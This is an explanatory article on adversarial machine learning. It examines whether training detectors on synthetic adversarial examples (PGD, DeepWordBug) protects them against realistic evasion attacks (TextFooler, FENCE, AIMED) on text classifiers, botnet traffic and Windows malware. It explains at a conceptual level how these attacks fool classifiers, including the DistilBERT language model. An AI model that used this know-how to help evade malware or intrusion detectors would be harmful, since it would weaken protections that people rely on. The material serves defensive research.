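# Whether adversarial examples resemble realistic attacks in feature space

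## Adversarial examples, realistic attacks and feature space

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses the term for samples whose classification an attacker can change to one of their choosing, often with a minimal alteration. It calls the attempt to produce them an evasion attack. Researchers demonstrated such attacks on spam filters in 2004 and, from 2013, on neural networks that classify images.

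Many of the standard methods for computing adversarial examples come from work on images, where almost any change to the pixels still leaves an image. Programs, network traffic and sentences are easier to break. An attacker who wants to get a malicious program past a detector needs a program that runs and does its damage, but the standard methods output a list of numbers, and there may be no working program with those numbers. A synthetic adversarial example (some papers say "unrealistic") comes from a method that does not check whether a working object with those numbers exists. A realistic attack ends in a valid object that still does what the attacker wants. Synthetic examples take little compute to produce, and the people who build detectors would like to train on them. Whether such training stops realistic attacks may depend on how closely the numbers in synthetic examples resemble those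 of realistic attacks.

### From a program file to a feature vector

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as malicious and benign. Most classifiers accept only numbers, so software first converts each object into a list of numbers of fixed length, called its feature vector. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) write this step as a function φ(z) = x. It maps an object z in the problem space, the set of real objects, to a vector x in the feature space, the set of vectors that a model can receive. The classifier then computes a score for each class from x and picks the class with the highest score.

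For example, *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) provides features from 1.1 million Windows program files, together with the code that extracts them. Some features are facts about the file, such as its size, how many functions it imports from system libraries, and whether it carries a digital signature. Others are summaries, such as the share of the file's bytes that take each of the 256 possible values. The names of imported functions are too varied for a column each, so the code uses a hash function, a fixed rule that turns text into a number, to assign each name to one of 1,024 bins. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) introduced the current version of the format, which has 2,568 numbers per file. Commercial antivirus products use machine learning alongside signatures of known threats and other heuristics, so a classifier of this sort is usually one layer of a defence.

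Nobody can rebuild the file from those numbers. Byte shares don't record the order of the bytes, and function names in the same bin are indistinguishable, so many different files can have the same vector. Many vectors also match no file. For example, a real file's byte shares add up to 1, so no file has a vector in which they add up to 1.3. Pierazzi and colleagues discuss this as the inverse feature-mapping problem. For software, φ is typically neither invertible nor differentiable, so an attacker who knows which vector would fool the model cannot calculate which edits to the file would produce it. This problem hardly arises with images, because the model receives the pixel values themselves.

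A single edit to a file also tends to change many feature values at once. Suppose a file has 1,000 bytes, of which 200 are zeros, so the share of zeros is 0.2. Adding 1,000 bytes of readable text lowers that share to 0.1 without removing any zeros, shifts the other shares, and increases the file size. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, advise against histogram features for this reason. They also give a smaller example in which an attacker swaps one system call for an equivalent one, lowering one count by 1 and raising another by 1.

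Pierazzi and colleagues call the unplanned part of such a change "side-effect features". An attacker aiming for the vector x + δ may insert code containing a particular function call, but the call needs valid parameters and imports, which also appear in the vector. The result is x + δ + η, where η represents the side effects. Computing the exact effect of η in advance is generally infeasible. The same inserted code can produce a different η in different programs, and η can raise or lower the classifier's score.

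Some changes are also harder to make than their opposites. Android malware detectors commonly represent an app as a long row of ones and zeros that mark whether each permission, function call or network address is present. As McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *REPLICANT*, an attacker turns a 0 into a 1 by adding the corresponding code. Turning a 1 into a 0 can be harder because it may mean removing something the malware needs to work.

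### Three kinds of attack

Attacks differ in what the attacker edits and in which rules the result must obey. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, write out an objective for each kind. Let x be the original vector, x̂ the altered one, H the classifier's decision, t the class that the attacker wants and D a measure of distance. The difference x̂ − x is the perturbation, δ. An unconstrained feature-space attack may change any feature, and its objective is

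minimise D(x, x̂) such that H(x̂) = t.

The best-known method of this kind is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It turns the objective round: the user fixes the largest perturbation allowed, and the algorithm searches within that limit for the vector on which the model errs most. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool for this search. It works as follows:

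1. Start from the original vector, or from a random point near it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient gives, for each feature, whether an increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every feature by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the total change now exceeds the limit, pull the vector back to the nearest allowed point (the "projection").
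5. Repeat from step 2.

Each round replaces x with Π(x + α · sign(∇L)), where ∇L is the gradient, α is the step size and Π is the projection. An older method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes only one such step.

No step in this loop refers to the object that the numbers describe. Step 3 can turn a count of imported functions into a fraction, and step 4 checks only the size of the change. NIST cites two research groups that tried to apply attacks from continuous domains, such as images, to data on network traffic, malicious web domains and phishing. Both groups produced infeasible examples.

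A constrained feature-space attack still edits numbers, but under stated domain rules. Its objective has one more condition, that x̂ must lie in the set of vectors that satisfy the rules:

minimise D(x, x̂) such that H(x̂) = t and x̂ ∈ X_Ω,

where Ω stands for the rules. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies on data in table form and describe the usual rules. Some features must stay fixed, such as a date of birth. Others have a valid range or type: an age is a whole number between 0 and 120. And some depend on each other, so that total debt must equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt. Of the 19 gradient-based attacks in the review, 13 were image methods that their designers had adapted, usually with an extra projection onto the valid vectors or a penalty for breaking a rule.

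In a problem-space attack the attacker edits the object itself, through a sequence T of transformations, and the vector follows from the edited object:

minimise |T| such that H(φ(T(z))) = t and T(z) satisfies the problem-space constraints.

Here |T| is the number of transformations. Pierazzi and colleagues instead have the attacker push the score as far towards the target class as the constraints permit. In both cases, φ provides no gradient to follow back to the file, so the attacker has to search, for example by trying mutations and keeping those that bring the score closer to the goal.

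Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a problem-space attack on an object can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the rules Ω that the problem-space constraints imply. The converse does not always hold, because a successful feature vector may not correspond to any object unless the attacker knows transformations that can produce every permitted change to the features. Attackers roughly meet this condition for images but seldom do for software.

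### Four conditions, and three meanings of "realistic"

An edited object can exist and still fail. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore set out four conditions that the designer of a problem-space attack should state explicitly, and McFadden and colleagues were still using the same four in 2026.

The first condition, available transformations, determines which edits the attacker can make. For example, pixel values in an image must remain whole numbers from 0 to 255, and an attacker may be able to add code to a program but not remove it. McFadden and colleagues use the term "capability set" for the changes an attacker can make to an object while keeping its function. They separate this set from the strategy for choosing among the changes, because a high success rate may be due more to a broad set than to a good strategy.

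Preserved semantics means that the edited object keeps its function or meaning. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues require the original and edited versions to pass the same suite of automated tests. This can miss differences in behavior that the tests don't cover.

Plausibility means that the object should look like an ordinary member of its kind to a person inspecting it. Altered source code, for instance, should look as though a programmer wrote it. The last condition, robustness to preprocessing, means that the attack should survive any filters that may be applied before the object reaches the model. An attack that depends on code that never runs, or on a permission that an app requests but never uses, is undone if a preprocessing tool removes that code or permission.

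The conditions help separate three meanings of "realistic". The first is that somebody could carry out the attack, because the edits are possible and the result is a valid object. The second is that the object keeps its function or meaning. An attack can meet the first and fail the second, even in a simple table. In the review of tabular attacks, Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan application in which an attacker changes "employed" to "unemployed". The record is valid and only one feature has changed, but it now describes a riskier applicant, whom the lender would be right to reject.

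A software attack that works on real files is not necessarily realistic. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) examined earlier problem-space attacks on Android detectors and found that the evaluations had mostly checked whether the modified app could be installed and started. Many of the attacks did not preserve the app's intended behaviour, so their published success rates were too high.

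The third claim is that attackers really do it. What they do can differ from what researchers build. In one set of phishing pages that NIST describes, the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and used no optimisation. A realistic attack, as defined at the start, needs only a valid object that keeps its function. Dyrmishi and colleagues, in the hardening study, also count constrained feature-space attacks as realistic, reasoning that a vector that obeys all the rules of a domain could occur in reality. This holds if the written rules are complete, which is hard to verify.

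### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial hardening covers any training that includes adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues gave its most demanding form, adversarial training, as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, y for the correct label of x, L for the loss and S for the set of allowed perturbations. For each training input, the inner part finds the perturbation in S that raises the current model's loss most; in practice, PGD does this approximately. The outer part adjusts θ to reduce the loss on these worst cases. The two alternate throughout training, so the model always trains on examples made against its latest version. If the loss became small for every perturbation in S, no attack within S could succeed, but attacks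 outside S still might.

For malware, McFadden and colleagues write the same formula with a different set in place of S, typically the changes that preserve a program's function. Much of the dispute over synthetic examples is about how these two sets relate. A defender who trains with PGD solves the problem for small perturbations of any feature and hopes that the solution carries over to function-preserving edits of any size. A perfect solution would carry over if the first set contained the second, but it usually does not. As Gimenez and colleagues point out, the victim never looks at the bytes of a malicious program, so the attacker has little reason to keep the change small. Training is also never perfect, and a partial solution may leave errors on the very inputs that realistic edits produce.

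The experiments often use two forms of hardening that take less computation than full adversarial training, which needs about 8 to 10 times the computation of normal training, according to a figure quoted by Dyrmishi and colleagues. In adversarial retraining, the defender runs an attack over the training data, adds the resulting examples to the original set and trains the model again on both. Some defenders repeat this for several rounds. Because the attack runs separately from the training, the method also suits models other than neural networks. In adversarial fine-tuning, the model first trains on ordinary data and then, for a few more passes, on adversarial examples alone. NIST still lists adversarial training among the most promising defences against evasion, while noting that it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

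The outcome of attacks can be measured by robust accuracy, the share of adversarial examples that the model classifies correctly, or by attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that make the model err. Mądry and colleagues' hardened model for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, reached 46% robust accuracy against their strongest attacks. The two measures add up to 100% when every attack starts from an input that the model had classified correctly, as Dyrmishi and colleagues note in the tabular review, but otherwise they may not. Suppose a detector misses 10 of 100 malicious files before any attack, and an attacker then successfully disguises 45 of the other 90. The attack success rate over those 90 is 50%, while the detector's accuracy over all 100 is 45%. Figures from different papers are comparable only if they cover the same inputs.

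Ideally a defender would harden a model on realistic examples from the start, but generating them takes much more time and work. In the hardening study, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that realistic attacks were slower than unrealistic ones by factors ranging from about 4 for text to more than 20,000 for malware. Someone also has to design transformations that meet the conditions above. Constrained attacks may need a domain expert to write the rules as formulas, and work with live malware requires an isolated machine. PGD is available in standard software libraries and needs little beyond prepared data. If training on its output made a model resist realistic attacks, defenders could avoid most of this time and work.

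## How resemblance is measured, and why it should matter for training

In the hardening study, Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a realistic attack and a synthetic one on the same originals and compared the results by direction, size, changed features and position. They wanted to explain why training on synthetic examples had worked in some domains and failed in others.

A small case with four features shows how the measures work. The original vector x is (0, 0, 0, 0), the realistic example is (3, 4, 0, 0) and the synthetic example is (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3). The nearest benign example that the model classifies correctly lies at distance 4. Because the original is all zeros, the realistic perturbation δr and the synthetic perturbation δs have the same values as their examples. Their Euclidean lengths are 5 and 0.6.

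### Direction, size and changed features

Cosine similarity compares directions:

cos(δr, δs) = (δr · δs) / (‖δr‖ ‖δs‖).

The dot product in the numerator multiplies the perturbations feature by feature and adds the results, and ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. A cosine of 1 means the perturbations point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Here the dot product is 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.1, the product of the lengths is 3, and the cosine is 0.7. Dividing by the lengths removes the effect of size, so shrinking the synthetic perturbation a hundredfold would still give 0.7.

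Aggressiveness supplies the size:

aggressiveness = ‖δ‖ / D(x, x_nn),

where x_nn is the nearest correctly classified example of the class the attacker wants. The realistic attack scores 5/4 = 1.25 and the synthetic one 0.6/4 = 0.15. Dyrmishi and colleagues introduced the ratio because raw distances in different datasets are not comparable. The nearest benign example stands in for the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes, but the boundary may be much closer to the original. The ratio also depends on which benign files the researcher happened to collect. A larger collection may contain a closer one, which raises the aggressiveness of an attack that has not changed at all.

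Feature overlap is the number of features that both attacks changed, divided by the number that either changed. The realistic attack changed two features and the synthetic attack changed all four, so the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. This ratio doesn't measure how far each feature moved or in which direction. It is also low for attacks that change many features. If a synthetic attack changes all 1,000 features and a realistic one changes 20, the overlap is only 0.02, even though the synthetic attack changed every feature that the realistic one did. Dyrmishi and colleagues instead plotted how often each attack changed each feature and, for botnet traffic, by how much, which preserves more detail.

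### Spread and t-SNE plots

A defender trains on thousands of examples, so it also matters how much of the feature space they cover. The hardening study measures this by intra-cluster dispersion:

dispersion = Σ ‖x̂ᵢ − c‖,

where the x̂ᵢ are the examples from one attack and c is their average. Because this is a sum, copying every example once doubles the score without covering any new ground. Dividing by the number of examples solves that problem. Neither version records where the centre is, so two equally dispersed sets may lie in entirely different regions.

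Researchers often look for such regions in a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map of high-dimensional data. The algorithm turns the distances from each point into probabilities that the other points are its neighbours. It then moves the points on the plane until the probabilities there match the original ones as closely as possible. A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours count. Dyrmishi and colleagues first reduced their data to 30 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and then tried five perplexity values and five random starts. In the botnet plots, the gap between the two attacks' clusters changed from run to run.

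*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to distrust such gaps. It proves that data with barely separated clusters can produce exactly the same plot as data with well-separated ones, because adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged. For example, if squared distances are 1 within clusters and 9 between them, adding 1,000 to each changes the distances from 1 and 3 to about 31.6 and 31.8. The clusters are then barely separated in the data, but the plot still shows the same gap.

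t-SNE can also hide outliers, which a very aggressive attack may produce. Bergam and colleagues tested a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent. t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the ordinary records, while a plain PCA plot kept most of them apart. When they ran PCA before t-SNE, as the hardening study did, they still found datasets with similar plots but very different separation. A t-SNE plot can suggest that two attacks reach different regions, but confirming it requires measuring distances in the original space.

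### Why resemblance could help

Let f be the model's score for "malicious" minus its score for "benign", so that the model detects a malicious file when f is above zero. Assume that f changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two inputs. After hardening, the model classifies the synthetic example correctly with margin m, meaning f(x + δs) = m. If d is the distance between the synthetic and the realistic example, the score can fall by at most L × d on the way from one to the other:

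f(x + δr) ≥ m − L × d.

The model therefore also detects the realistic example whenever L × d < m. In the worked example the difference between the two vectors is (2.7, 3.7, −0.3, −0.3), so d = 4.6. With L = 0.1, any margin above 0.46 is enough.

The distance depends on both sizes and on the cosine:

d² = ‖δr‖² + ‖δs‖² − 2 ‖δr‖ ‖δs‖ cos(δr, δs).

For the example, this gives 25 + 0.36 − 4.2 = 21.16, the square of 4.6. If both perturbations have length 1, the formula simplifies to d = √(2 − 2 cos). The distance is then 0.45 for a cosine of 0.90 and 1.10 for a cosine of 0.39, so the less similar pair needs about two and a half times the margin.

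Direction affects the distance much less when the two perturbations differ greatly in size. If the synthetic perturbation in the example pointed in the same direction as the realistic one, the distance would fall only from 4.6 to 4.4. Lengthening the synthetic perturbation from 0.6 to 3.5 without changing its direction would reduce the distance to about 3.6, the minimum for a cosine of 0.7. However, a large synthetic perturbation may land among benign files, and a model that learns to classify that region as malicious will raise more false alarms.

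The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When L × d exceeds m, the realistic example may still be safe, because L describes the steepest change in the score anywhere, and the attack may move in a direction where the score changes little. A model that used only the third feature would give (3, 4, 0, 0) the same score as the original, however far away the synthetic example was.

The argument also covers only one original and one fixed realistic example. An attacker can start from new files and search again after the hardening, and the new perturbations may resemble the synthetic ones less. Some models have no finite L, including the random forest that Dyrmishi and colleagues used for malware. A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees, so its score jumps when a feature crosses a threshold.

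### When robustness carries over from one attack to another

More general results compare all the perturbations a defender trains against with all those an attacker can make. In the easy case, the first set contains the second, so robustness carries over regardless of the cosine similarity between typical examples. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) call this case learning with a foreseen adversary in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*.

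They then let the attacker's set T be larger than the training set S, and bound the extra loss:

R_T − R_S ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T).

R is the average worst-case loss under each set. The function h is the part of the model that turns an input into an internal representation, and V(h, T) is the average, over inputs, of the largest distance between two representations that the attacker can produce from the same input. The constants σ and ρ limit how fast the final classifier and the loss respond. A defender who does not know T cannot compute V(h, T), so the three researchers assume that it stays small when V(h, S) is small. They added a penalty on V(h, S) during training, and on image datasets this could improve accuracy against attacks left out of training.

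Function-preserving edits to software seldom fit either pattern, but a later theorem drops the requirement that one set contain the other. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, show that the gap in loss between any two attacks is at most

M × (A₁ + A₂) + a term that shrinks as the sample grows,

where A₁ and A₂ are the average largest distances that each attack can move the model's logits, its raw class scores, and M limits how fast the loss responds to them. Nothing in this bound compares the two attacks with each other. They may point in unrelated directions, and the gap will still be small if neither moves the scores much. So resemblance is only one route to protection, and a model that reacts weakly to both attacks is another. Penalising movement of the logits gave a 5.48% gain in accuracy against the worst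 of several image attacks. The bound is less help in predicting failure, since a large value permits a gap without implying one.

Robustness to one attack can even rule out robustness to another. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) analyse a task, introduced by Tsipras and colleagues, in which one strong feature usually matches the label and many weak features are each weakly correlated with it. An attacker who can change every feature slightly can reverse all the weak ones, so a robust model must rely on the strong feature. If the attacker can instead make one large change, they can flip the strong feature, so a robust model must rely on the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, averaged over the two attacks, every model errs at least half the time, which is no better than always giving the same answer. These two attacks would score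 very low on resemblance. With 100 features in total, an equal change to all of them has a cosine of at most 0.1 with a change to the strong feature alone, and the overlap is 0.01.

Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that the task is much simpler than real data, but they saw milder conflicts on images. Models trained against several kinds of perturbation together usually made 5–10% more errors than models trained against each kind separately. One model for handwritten digits seemed to resist three kinds but was only 52% accurate against attacks that did not use gradients. It had learned to make its gradients useless to the attacker while staying vulnerable, so robustness that appears to carry over from one attack to another may only mean that the second attack was too weak.

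Other measurements on images also show that transfer is unreliable. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training against elastic deformations, which bend an image, transferred poorly to other perturbations and sometimes lowered robustness to them. The result can depend on perturbation size, so the paper recommends testing a wide range of sizes. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lₚ-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) compares perturbations with a small total change to perturbations with a small change in each pixel. In its four comparisons, no perturbation of either kind fell within the limit set for the other. Even with images, a defender can seldom count on one set of perturbations containing the other.

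### What can distort the measurements

Cosine similarity depends on the units of the features. Measuring the first feature in the worked example in units ten times smaller would multiply its values by ten and raise the cosine from 0.7 to 0.99. Doing the same to the third feature instead would lower the cosine to 0.14. A model with adjusted weights could give the same outputs in all three cases. Aggressiveness also depends on the units, because the attack and the nearest benign example usually differ from the original in different features.

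Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, prove a version of this for a class of recommendation models. Some rescalings change the cosines but none of the predictions, and one of them makes every item completely dissimilar to every other. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) traces the effect more generally to the choice of coordinates. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem disappears when a model learns vectors of length 1, for which cosine and distance always rank pairs in the same order of closeness. That defence does not apply to the feature vectors of programs, whose lengths vary.

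The usual remedy for raw features is to standardise them by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, as Dyrmishi and colleagues did for botnet traffic. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few dimensions made cosines between language models' internal representations uninformative, and that standardising the representations brought the cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity. But standardising is still a choice of units. A feature that is almost always zero has a small standard deviation, so a single change to it counts heavily after standardising.

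A cosine also has to be judged against a baseline. Two random directions in n dimensions are nearly at right angles when n is large. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) made this piece of folklore precise. The angle typically differs from 90 degrees by about 1/√n radians, according to a lemma in *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010), so the typical cosine is also about 1/√n. This is 0.5 for four features but only 0.02 for the 2,568 features of the current EMBER format. By this standard, a cosine of 0.39 would be a strong resemblance in a malware dataset.

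But attacks are more constrained than random directions. The Android attack by McFadden and colleagues, for example, transplants code from benign apps into malware, so it can only change features from 0 to 1. If a synthetic attack raises all n features equally and a realistic attack adds any k of them, the cosine between the two perturbations is √(k/n). Adding 100 features out of 1,000 gives 0.32, whichever 100 the attacker picks. The same formula gives 0.71 in the worked example, so the measured 0.7 reflects little more than that both attacks raise features and one raises half of them. A fairer baseline would compare each realistic perturbation with the synthetic perturbation of a different file. If the cosine barely drops, the resemblance isn't specific to the file.

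A few extreme values can also make the mean misleading. If 99 files have an aggressiveness of 1 and one has 4,000, the mean is about 41, which is far from every file's value. Aggressiveness can be very high when a malicious file has an almost identical benign neighbour, because the ratio then divides by a number close to zero. Such extreme values may have affected the hardening study, where the realistic malware attack has a mean aggressiveness of 42.26. The same table contains a standard deviation of 629.34, which probably belongs to this attack because no other mean in the table is large enough to go with it. The median and the full distribution would show whether a typical file moved that far.

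Finally, the result depends on where in the model the researcher measures. Xu, Tao and colleagues altered the style of images, such as colours and outlines, in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (2020). They used "feature space" to mean the activity of a model's inner layers. Their changes were much larger in pixels than those of standard attacks but similar or smaller in the inner layers, so which attack counts as more aggressive would depend on the layer.

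Dyrmishi and colleagues compared botnet and malware examples by their input features. They compared sentences by their representations in the model's last hidden layer, since they had no usable input vectors for text. A high cosine similarity in that layer may be weak evidence that two attacks are alike. With two classes, the model's prediction depends on a single direction in that layer, and every successful attack has to move the example far enough along it to cross the decision boundary, so two attacks will share that movement even if they have nothing else in common.

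Evidence from image models suggests that this shared movement can dominate. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained networks until the last-layer representations of each class clustered tightly around their average. Attacked images then "leaped" from their own class to the neighbourhood of another, with only a small deviation in angle. In this arrangement, the class averages, measured from their common centre, have a cosine of −1/(C − 1) with each other, where C is the number of classes. For two classes the cosine is −1, so the averages lie on opposite sides of the centre and all successful attacks on one class would move along nearly the same line. The effect may be weaker in the hardening study, which trained text models for five epochs (passes over the data), while Su and colleagues trained for 400 and used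 datasets with 10 or more classes. One check would be to measure the cosine between a realistic perturbation and the step from the original to a randomly chosen example of the target class. If that is as high as the cosine between the realistic and adversarial perturbations, the similarity reflects the change of class rather than a resemblance between the attacks.

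## A comparison across text, botnet traffic and Windows malware

The hardening study, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023, used the same models to measure how closely adversarial examples resemble realistic attacks and how well hardening protects against those attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues looked for domains with constrained inputs, public datasets and a realistic attack whose code they could run. Few domains qualified. Some published attacks produced partly broken objects, and others obeyed only some of a domain's rules. When the team could choose between attacks, they usually took the fastest. They chose short texts, traffic from botnets (networks of infected computers under an attacker's remote control) and Windows malware.

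In each domain, the study compared an ordinary model with one hardened on synthetic adversarial examples and one hardened on the same number of realistic ones. It tested all of them against the realistic attack. The defender is assumed to lack either the attacker's tool or the resources to run it thousands of times. The attacker needs only one success per object, which took at most four attempts on average.

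| Domain | Model | Hardening | Synthetic attack (seconds per example) | Realistic attack (seconds per example) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DistilBERT, a small language model | Fine-tuning | DeepWordBug (0.15) | TextFooler (0.70), PWWS (0.57) |
| Botnet traffic | Neural network | Adversarial training | PGD (0.12) | FENCE (0.95) |
| Windows malware | Random forest | Retraining | PGD (0.002), MoEvA2 (36) | AIMED (45.3) |

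At these speeds, generating 1,500 malware examples takes about 19 hours with AIMED and three seconds with PGD. MoEvA2, which applies written domain rules, would take 15 hours, only slightly less than AIMED.

### Text

The team trained DistilBERT on three datasets. Rotten Tomatoes contains positive and negative film reviews, Tweet Offensive contains offensive and inoffensive tweets, and AG News contains news items on four topics. The texts are short, averaging 18 words for the reviews and 39 for the news items.

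TextFooler finds the words that most influence the model's answer and replaces them with words of similar meaning. For example, it can turn "poorly executed comedy" into "faintly executed comedy". PWWS also substitutes synonyms but uses a different score to choose which words to replace and in what order. DeepWordBug targets influential words too, but changes their characters, producing "pKorly executed comedy".

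All three attacks edit real text, and anyone could post a misspelled review. Dyrmishi and colleagues call DeepWordBug unrealistic because its output is ungrammatical and looks suspicious. When they ran the successful examples through an automatic proofreading service, it filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's and 7.31% of TextFooler's. DeepWordBug fails two of the four conditions for problem-space attacks, plausibility and robustness to preprocessing, but it could still work against a system with no spelling checker. The proofreader also can't detect whether a sentence has kept its meaning, and a later survey found that people often notice TextFooler-style substitutions.

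For hardening, the model trained for one epoch on ordinary text and four on adversarial examples. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Test attack | Ordinary model | Hardened with DeepWordBug | Hardened with TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | TextFooler | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | PWWS | 12.22 | 19.57 | 27.51 |
| Tweet Offensive | TextFooler | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
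| Tweet Offensive | PWWS | 18.45 | 28.01 | 44.95 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| AG News | PWWS | 32.37 | 39.87 | 45.72 |

DeepWordBug helped in all six comparisons, by 1 to 10 percentage points, while TextFooler helped by 10 to 32. Even the best hardened model misclassified more than half of the attacked texts.

The PWWS rows are the fairer test, because neither hardened model had trained on PWWS. In those rows, hardening with DeepWordBug produced 36% to 56% of the improvement that hardening with TextFooler did. When the test attack was TextFooler, that share was only 12% to 31%. Some of TextFooler's advantage therefore comes from training and testing on the same attack. But hardening with TextFooler was still clearly better against PWWS, perhaps because TextFooler and PWWS both substitute synonyms.

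The paper puts the largest shortfall from synthetic hardening at 16.94 points, for PWWS on Tweet Offensive, but the gap for TextFooler on the same dataset is 24.01 points. It also calls the effect on ordinary accuracy negligible, although DeepWordBug lowered it by 3.9 points on Tweet Offensive and TextFooler lowered it by 3.2 on Rotten Tomatoes.

Extending the DeepWordBug fine-tuning from 5 epochs to 20 gave the model about four times as many adversarial examples. Robust accuracy fluctuated but never reached the level that fine-tuning on TextFooler examples had achieved in 5 epochs.

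The weak protection is surprising because the two attacks look similar in direction and size. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured both in the last hidden layer of the ordinary model, on the two binary datasets. The mean cosine similarity between DeepWordBug and TextFooler perturbations was 0.89 on Rotten Tomatoes and 0.92 on Tweet Offensive. Mean aggressiveness was 0.90 for DeepWordBug and 0.84 for TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes, and 0.78 and 0.80, respectively, on Tweet Offensive.

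The attacks differed more in spread. TextFooler's dispersion score was 39% higher than DeepWordBug's for negative reviews, 72% higher for positive reviews and 104% higher for offensive tweets, but only 6% higher for inoffensive ones. In the t-SNE plots, DeepWordBug's examples formed dense clumps, while TextFooler's spread along the boundary between the classes. Because the score is a sum, TextFooler's would also be higher if it fooled the model more often.

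### Botnet traffic

The botnet data come from CTU-13, a standard collection of labelled network traffic. The team chose three botnets, Neris, Rbot and Virut, because each appears in at least two recordings, so they could train on some and test on another. Botnet traffic makes up only 0.74% of examples for Neris and Virut and 0.25% for Rbot. The features are counts and totals that depend on one another. For example, the number of bytes must equal the number of connections multiplied by the bytes per connection.

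FENCE follows the model's gradient, as PGD does, but groups features linked by a rule into families. It changes the feature with the largest gradient, then recalculates the rest of its family so that the rules still hold. A binary search keeps the total change below a set limit.

The team knew of no problem-space attack on botnet detectors. They accept FENCE, a constrained feature-space attack, as realistic because its design guarantees that its examples can be mapped back to raw data. They also checked the examples against written rules for the dataset, and all of FENCE's examples passed while none of PGD's did. This is weaker evidence of realism than running a modified program.

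Both forms of hardening ran for 10 epochs, with five attack steps per example and a perturbation limit of 12 in Euclidean length. The team changed PGD to stop as soon as it fooled the model, which was meant to preserve ordinary accuracy. In the final test, FENCE ran for 100 steps.

The ordinary models correctly classified 0% of FENCE's examples on Neris, 84.85% on Rbot and 70.84% on Virut. After hardening with either PGD or FENCE, robust accuracy was 100% on all three. Hardening with PGD reduced ROC AUC on unaltered traffic less than hardening with FENCE did. ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a random botnet example above a random normal one, so random guessing gives 50%. On Virut, it fell from 79.96% to 78.75% with PGD and to 71.91% with FENCE.

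Neris is the most informative of the three datasets. The ordinary Rbot model already resisted most attacks, and it is a poor detector, with an AUC of 63.52%.

The perfect scores could also mean that the hardened models labelled nearly everything as botnet traffic. That could produce a robust accuracy of 100% without changing AUC, because only robust accuracy depends on the threshold at which a model raises an alarm. The false alarm rate would show whether this happened. The hardened models may also have merely made their gradients useless to FENCE, as Tramèr and Boneh's digit classifier did to gradient-based attacks. An attack that does not use gradients would help to show whether they did.

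The paper's discussion lists PGD's robust accuracy as 99.70%, 0.7 points above FENCE, although both reach 100% in the results. The discussion's figures come from an earlier version of the study, which had a single botnet dataset and an ordinary model with 3.70% robust accuracy. The team cites PGD's lead as a reason for not testing larger numbers of synthetic botnet examples, but with both methods at 100%, more examples could not have raised robust accuracy anyway.

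The mean cosine similarity between PGD and FENCE perturbations was 0.88 on Neris, 0.97 on Rbot and 0.90 on Virut. Their sizes matched less well, with mean aggressiveness of 0.12 for PGD and 0.49 for FENCE on Neris, 0.06 and 0.09 on Rbot, and 0.13 and 0.54 on Virut. FENCE perturbations were therefore about four times as large as PGD's on Neris and Virut, although Dyrmishi and colleagues call the values similar because the differences are small in absolute terms.

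PGD changed every feature it was allowed to change, mostly by small amounts. FENCE left most features unchanged and changed only two substantially. Both made their largest change to the same feature, the total bytes sent from port 443, which normally carries encrypted web traffic. The team concludes that changing this feature does the most to make the model classify botnet traffic as normal.

That shared feature may also account for the high cosine similarity. If FENCE changed only the port 443 feature, a cosine of 0.88 would mean that this feature made up 77% of the squared length of PGD's perturbation (0.88² ≈ 0.77). The matching direction and the matching feature would then be largely the same piece of evidence.

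### Windows malware

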